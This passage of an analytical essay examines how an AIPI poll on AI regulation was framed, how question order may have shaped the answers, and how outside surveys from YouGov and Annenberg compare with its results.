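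But the eight results are less independent than they look, because AIPI wrote all the questions. AIPI says in its report that most policy questions paired each option with its strongest objection. In question 26, which produced the 78%, the case for regulation was that it would stop AI from helping to create bioweapons or escaping human control. The case for no regulation contained no argument, only an explanation that users would be responsible for illegal activity. A sceptic of regulation would surely have mentioned cheaper medicine or competition with China.

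Question order may also have contributed. The lowest figure, 59%, comes from the survey's first question about AI. By question 26, respondents had read repeatedly about bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But support didn't rise steadily, since question 16 got only 62%, and the later questions also described different policies. AIPI mentions split-sample experiments in its methods, but the published results show no separate groups for these eight questions. If the same people answered all of them, some may have favoured oversight in question 13 partly because they had just done so in question 12.

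AIPI also points out that it had YouGov repeat a set of its questions in 2023 and that the results closely matched. YouGov used identical wording, so the match is reassuring about AIPI's panel but can't show whether another pollster's questions would get the same answers.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) gives some outside support for the direction. It reports a summer survey, begun less than a week after AIPI's ended, in which 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, the same as in the spring. Annenberg also found 61% opposed to local data centres, close to the 57% that AIPI got when the alternative was a data centre without AI rules. Perhaps people who hear only "data centre" picture an unregulated one, though opposition to local data centres was also rising quickly that year.

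These results don't show which threats people want the government to tackle first. In all eight framings, the alternative was lighter oversight or none. A voter who cared only about deepfakes and biased software could have chosen the stricter option every time, simply because strict rules seemed better than weak ones. To learn which threats voters put first, AIPI would have had to ask them to choose between safety reviews for future models and rules on present harms, with both described as equally strict.
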